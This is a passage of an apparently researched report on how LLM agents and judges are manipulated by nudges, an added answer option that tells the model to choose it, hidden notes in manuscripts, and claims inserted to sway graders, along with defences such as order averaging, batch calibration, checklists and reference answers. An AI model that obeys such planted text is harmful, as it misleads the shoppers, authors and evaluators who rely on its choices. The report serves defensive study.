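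A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight models in a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets, which hold different numbers of each prize. The player can see what each prize is worth, but must spend points to see how many of each a basket holds.

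The researchers compared the models with people under three ordinary nudges. They offered one basket as the default, suggested a basket before or after the player had chosen, or made information about one prize cheaper to reveal. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports a later version of the study, with 14 models. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) gives the following results from that version.

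| Behaviour | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the default basket | 88% | 99–100% in several models |
| Accepted a random suggestion made early | 35% | Much higher in many models |
| Accepted a suggestion made late | 25% | 7–13% in some models |
| Followed a highlight that pointed to less useful information | 57% | 83–100% in most models |

The results for defaults are less worrying than they look. In the 2025 version, people chose the default basket 51% of the time even when it wasn't marked as the default, and most models were similar. Marking it raised that rate by 37 percentage points for people and by nearly 50 for the most compliant models. Accepting the default was also a good strategy, because that basket had the most prizes. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku accepted it almost every time and earned an average of 179.5 points, compared with 174.9 for people and 183.6 for perfect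 play.

Early suggestions are better evidence of a weakness, because the researchers picked the suggested basket at random. All eight models in the 2025 version accepted them more often than people did, at rates from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o earned 171.4 points without suggestions, about the same as people, but no model earned more than 158.9 with early suggestions. Early suggestions hardly changed people's earnings.

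Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the default at first unless it had seen examples of people playing, though it often chose the default basket later. A platform that relied on the model accepting the default immediately would have failed. The platform also controls all of these nudges, so they are more useful to a shop promoting its own brand than to an outside seller.

Cherep and colleagues used a simple game, but *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* also found large, predictable shifts in agents' choices in realistic online shopping. Reasoning models were sometimes closer to people in how strongly they responded to nudges. According to Dolan, the researchers estimate that agents with this level of resistance could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run as standard models.

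### Adding an option that asks to be chosen

In *OI-Bench*, Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined a persuasive message with a change to the list of options. They took 3,000 four-option questions on knowledge, logic and common sense, and added a fifth option, E, which told the model to choose E instead of offering an answer. They wrote 16 versions of this message and tested 12 models. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer changed from right to wrong, even if the model didn't choose E.

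| Content of option E | Attack success rate | Net fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as a regulator or experts recommending E | 9.2% | 2.0 points |
| A reward, such as extra marks | 12.7% | 4.8 points |
| A threat, such as a score of zero for any other answer | 19.8% | 10.9 points |
| Other messages, such as "Please choose E" | 13.6% | 5.7 points |

Accuracy fell by less than the success rate because the extra option also turned some wrong answers into right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 80% to between 86% and 87%, whichever kind of message the option contained. Liou and colleagues counted unreadable replies as wrong and didn't measure how often right answers became wrong when the same question was simply repeated. The success rates therefore overstate how often someone trying to get a model to pick E would succeed.

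Appeals to authority were the weakest kind of message on average, although expert recommendations were among the strongest cues in the shopping experiment. Those recommendations supported a plausible choice of headphones, whereas the appeals to authority argued for option E, which couldn't answer the question. Threats worked best on eight models and the miscellaneous messages on the other four. The content of the message mattered a lot with GPT-5, where appeals to authority succeeded 3% of the time and threats 20%.

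These attacks succeeded more often when the researchers swapped the added option with one of the original four. The success rate rose from 28% to 38% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 16% to 41% on Qwen3-8B and from 19% to 32% on DeepSeek V3.2. Some of this increase may be an ordinary order effect, because the swap also moved an original option, sometimes the right answer, to the end. The researchers could have separated the two effects by moving a harmless fifth option in the same way.

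Simple defences were unreliable. On Qwen3-8B, adding a warning to the prompt raised the manipulation's average success rate across the three sets of questions from 18% to 31%. The average was 34% on a related model with extra safety training. Two methods of training Qwen3-8B to prefer responses that rejected the added option lowered the average to between 14% and 15%, but they raised the success rate on the knowledge questions from 7% to between 15% and 17%.

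### Notes to a grader

When a model grades work by a student or developer, that person can write a message to the model in the text. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* tested this with 180 medical manuscripts. Even after the researchers warned the models that manuscripts might contain hidden text, recommendations changed for 39% of manuscripts with Claude, 83% with ChatGPT, 86% with Gemini and 99% with DeepSeek. These figures include any recommendations that would have changed without the hidden text.

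Recognising the text wasn't enough to protect a model. DeepSeek recognised it in 61% of the manuscripts but changed nearly all its recommendations. Claude recognised it in 99% and still changed more than a third.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested option order and notes to the grader on the same judges, including 14 typed decision models. He swapped the order of paired responses in JudgeBench, a test of whether a judge can pick the correct answer. In a separate test, he added a note to the worse response claiming that someone had checked it and found it correct. The instructions told every judge to ignore such claims. The table shows how often each change altered a verdict. The last two columns count only verdicts that were right without the note.

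| Judge | Order swapped | Note added, verdicts averaged over both orders | Note added, responses scored separately on a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Perplexity Decider 1.2 | 7.7% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Jev 1.14 | 11.4% | 23.3% | 4.9% |
| Mercury-Decide | 12.9% | 49.0% | 19.8% |
| Kev-4B | 38.6% | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29.3% | 2.3% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 2.6% | 0.4% | Not tested |

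Sensitivity to order and susceptibility to notes are different weaknesses. Haiku 5.5 changed many verdicts after a swap but hardly any after the note, while Mercury-Decide did the opposite. A developer who picks the judge least sensitive to order may therefore pick one that is easy to manipulate.

The note also fails the transfer condition, because it can backfire on a different judge. With the note on the worse response, Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%. Subramanian suggests that some judges treat such a claim as evidence against the response. A writer who tested the note on Mercury-Decide and then submitted work to Haiku would have made that work less likely to be chosen.

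### Cancelling order effects

An evaluator can remove most of the position effect by asking the question in both orders and averaging the results, because the effect changes sign when the options swap places. A cue in X's description moves with X, so averaging doesn't remove its effect. For example, suppose that in the earlier formula the model's preference for X on its merits (m) is −0.4, the position effect (b) is 0.5 and the cue's effect (c) is 0.6. The probabilities of choosing X are then as follows.

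| | X first | X second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 52% | 29% | 41% |
| Cue for X | 67% | 43% | 55% |

Without the cue, averaging corrects a mistake, since the model slightly prefers X when X comes first but rejects it overall. Averaging gives a stable but wrong answer when the cue is present. To cancel the cue's effect in the same way, the evaluator would also have to ask the question with the cue attached to the other option, making four calls to the model in total, though an evaluator who can identify the cue well enough to move it can delete it instead.

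The number of calls needed to deal with order effects rises quickly with the number of items. The table shows how many are needed to rank 20 products.

| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| One list in random order | 1 |
| One list, rotated so that every product takes every place | 20 |
| Each product scored alone | 20 |
| Every pair, in one order | 190 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 380 |
| One list in every possible order | About 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

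Randomizing the order stops sellers from exploiting position, because nobody knows in advance who will benefit. It doesn't make individual decisions consistent, so a customer might still get a different recommendation on a second try. Averaging over different orders improves consistency but doesn't always eliminate order effects. In the earlier experiment with 20 options, about a tenth of the answers still depended on the original order after researchers averaged over every rotation.

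The extra calls also do little for accuracy if the judge is already good. Averaging both orders raised the accuracy of Kev-4B, a small open decision model, by 5.5 points on JudgeBench. For four stronger decision models, averaging changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +1.4 points across three larger test sets. Asking Kev-4B three differently worded questions in both orders took six calls and gave no consistent improvement over the two calls needed for one question.

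### Reducing the effect of layout

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods for making models less sensitive to layout, using 52 multiple-choice and classification tasks and eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. For most methods, it tested whether the spread between the best and worst of ten layouts was smaller than with a standard prompt containing two worked examples.

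| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each answer's average log probability over a batch of questions | Smaller spread in six of eight models, higher accuracy in all eight |
| Template ensembles | Averages the answers' probabilities over several layouts | Smaller spread in four models, but lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalises answers whose probabilities vary when random tokens change | Worst average ranking for prediction quality |
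| Fine-tuning on varied layouts | Trains the model on the same content in different layouts | Much higher accuracy, but a smaller spread in only one model and a larger one in another |
| Fine-tuning with a consistency penalty | Also penalises different answers to different layouts | Larger spread and lower accuracy than fine-tuning on varied layouts alone |

Batch calibration was the best method overall, and it needs almost no extra computing. For each question x and possible answer y, it calculates

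adjusted score = log p(y | x) − average of log p(y) over the batch

If a layout makes the model favour "approve" for every application, the subtraction removes that preference, but it can also remove a correct one. If 90% of the applications break the lending rules, "deny" should have a high average probability, and subtracting that average would push some decisions toward approval. When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the tasks so that 90% of the cases had the same correct answer, batch calibration's performance fell more than any other method's.

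Larger models varied much less across layouts to begin with. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16 to 19 for two of the smaller models, although the larger models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Taking a majority vote over several layouts reduced their averages to 1.8 and 2.8 points. Voting worked better than averaging probabilities because one bad layout has less influence on a vote. It also works with commercial services that don't reveal probabilities, but each extra layout needs another call.

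These methods help make decisions consistent, but they do little against a dishonest seller. A claim that experts recommend a product stays the same in every layout, so a vote over layouts will count it every time. Batch calibration won't reliably remove its effect either, because the claim favours one product in one comparison rather than the same answer label throughout the batch.

### Scoring items separately and using a reference answer

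A model that scores each item alone can't favour the first one in a list. Subramanian tested this approach by having the decision models answer a checklist of questions about each response, such as whether it followed every instruction. On LLMBar, which tests how well judges recognise responses that follow instructions, the checklist raised the accuracy of four weaker models by 8 to 17 points compared with choosing between two responses. It made almost no difference to the strongest models.

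Checklists also made most of the vulnerable judges more resistant to the note, cutting Jev's rate of reversed verdicts from 23.3% to 4.9%. A general claim of quality may sway answers to several specific questions less than it sways one overall judgement. But the protection isn't dependable, since the rate for one model, Span-02, rose from 20.2% to 23.0%. *The Ranking Blind Spot* found that passages written to change a model's ranking task or criteria worked under several ranking schemes, so a new scheme may not stop a manipulator.

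Scoring responses separately also requires a fine enough scale. When general-purpose models rated 16 responses to the same question on a scale from 1 to 6, an average of 10 to 15 responses shared the top score. On a scale from 1 to 100, only about two to four did.

With a reference answer, a grader checks whether a response reaches the right result instead of judging which response is better. In Subramanian's test, GPT-5.6 wrote one short answer to each question, and the decision models checked whether each response agreed with it. On JudgeBench, 11 of the 14 decision models reached 90% to 93% accuracy with these references. Without them, their accuracy had ranged from 69% to 85%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% without a reference, but picking the best of 16 responses with it cost 13 cents, compared with about half a cent using Jev and a reference.

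A reference can also make style matter less. Without a reference, Jev's accuracy was 12.9 points lower when the worse response was more elaborate than when the better response was. With a reference, the gap was 0.1 points. Writers control the length and polish of their answers, so closing this gap removes an influence they could easily exploit.

The method works only when there is a right answer to check against. On RewardBench 2, which includes many open-ended requests, 11 of the 14 models were less accurate with a reference than with a checklist. There is no correct reference answer for which headphones someone will enjoy or which summary reads better, and endorsements tend to have the most influence on choices like these.

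### Removing or verifying endorsements

The most direct defence against a false endorsement is to keep it away from the model. A shop could remove every claim about popularity or expert approval from sellers' descriptions before the assistant reads them, but this would also remove true claims that help customers. The shop could keep more information by verifying claims instead. It knows how many units it has sold, so it can delete a seller's claim of 10,000 customers and supply its own sales figure for every product. For an expert recommendation, it could require a named expert and a published review.

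Telling a model to ignore endorsements is a weaker defence. Invented reader votes influenced typed decision models even when they were instructed to judge only the text, and most recommendations still changed despite warnings about hidden text in manuscripts.

Cleaning a document is risky because a person or model must decide which sentences are evidence and which are promotion, and some, such as "Lasts 40 hours on one charge", are both. A shop can check its system by measuring the price-equivalent of an unverified claim. If an unverified best-seller claim is still worth 13% of the price, as it was to GPT-4o for headphones, the cleaning hasn't worked.
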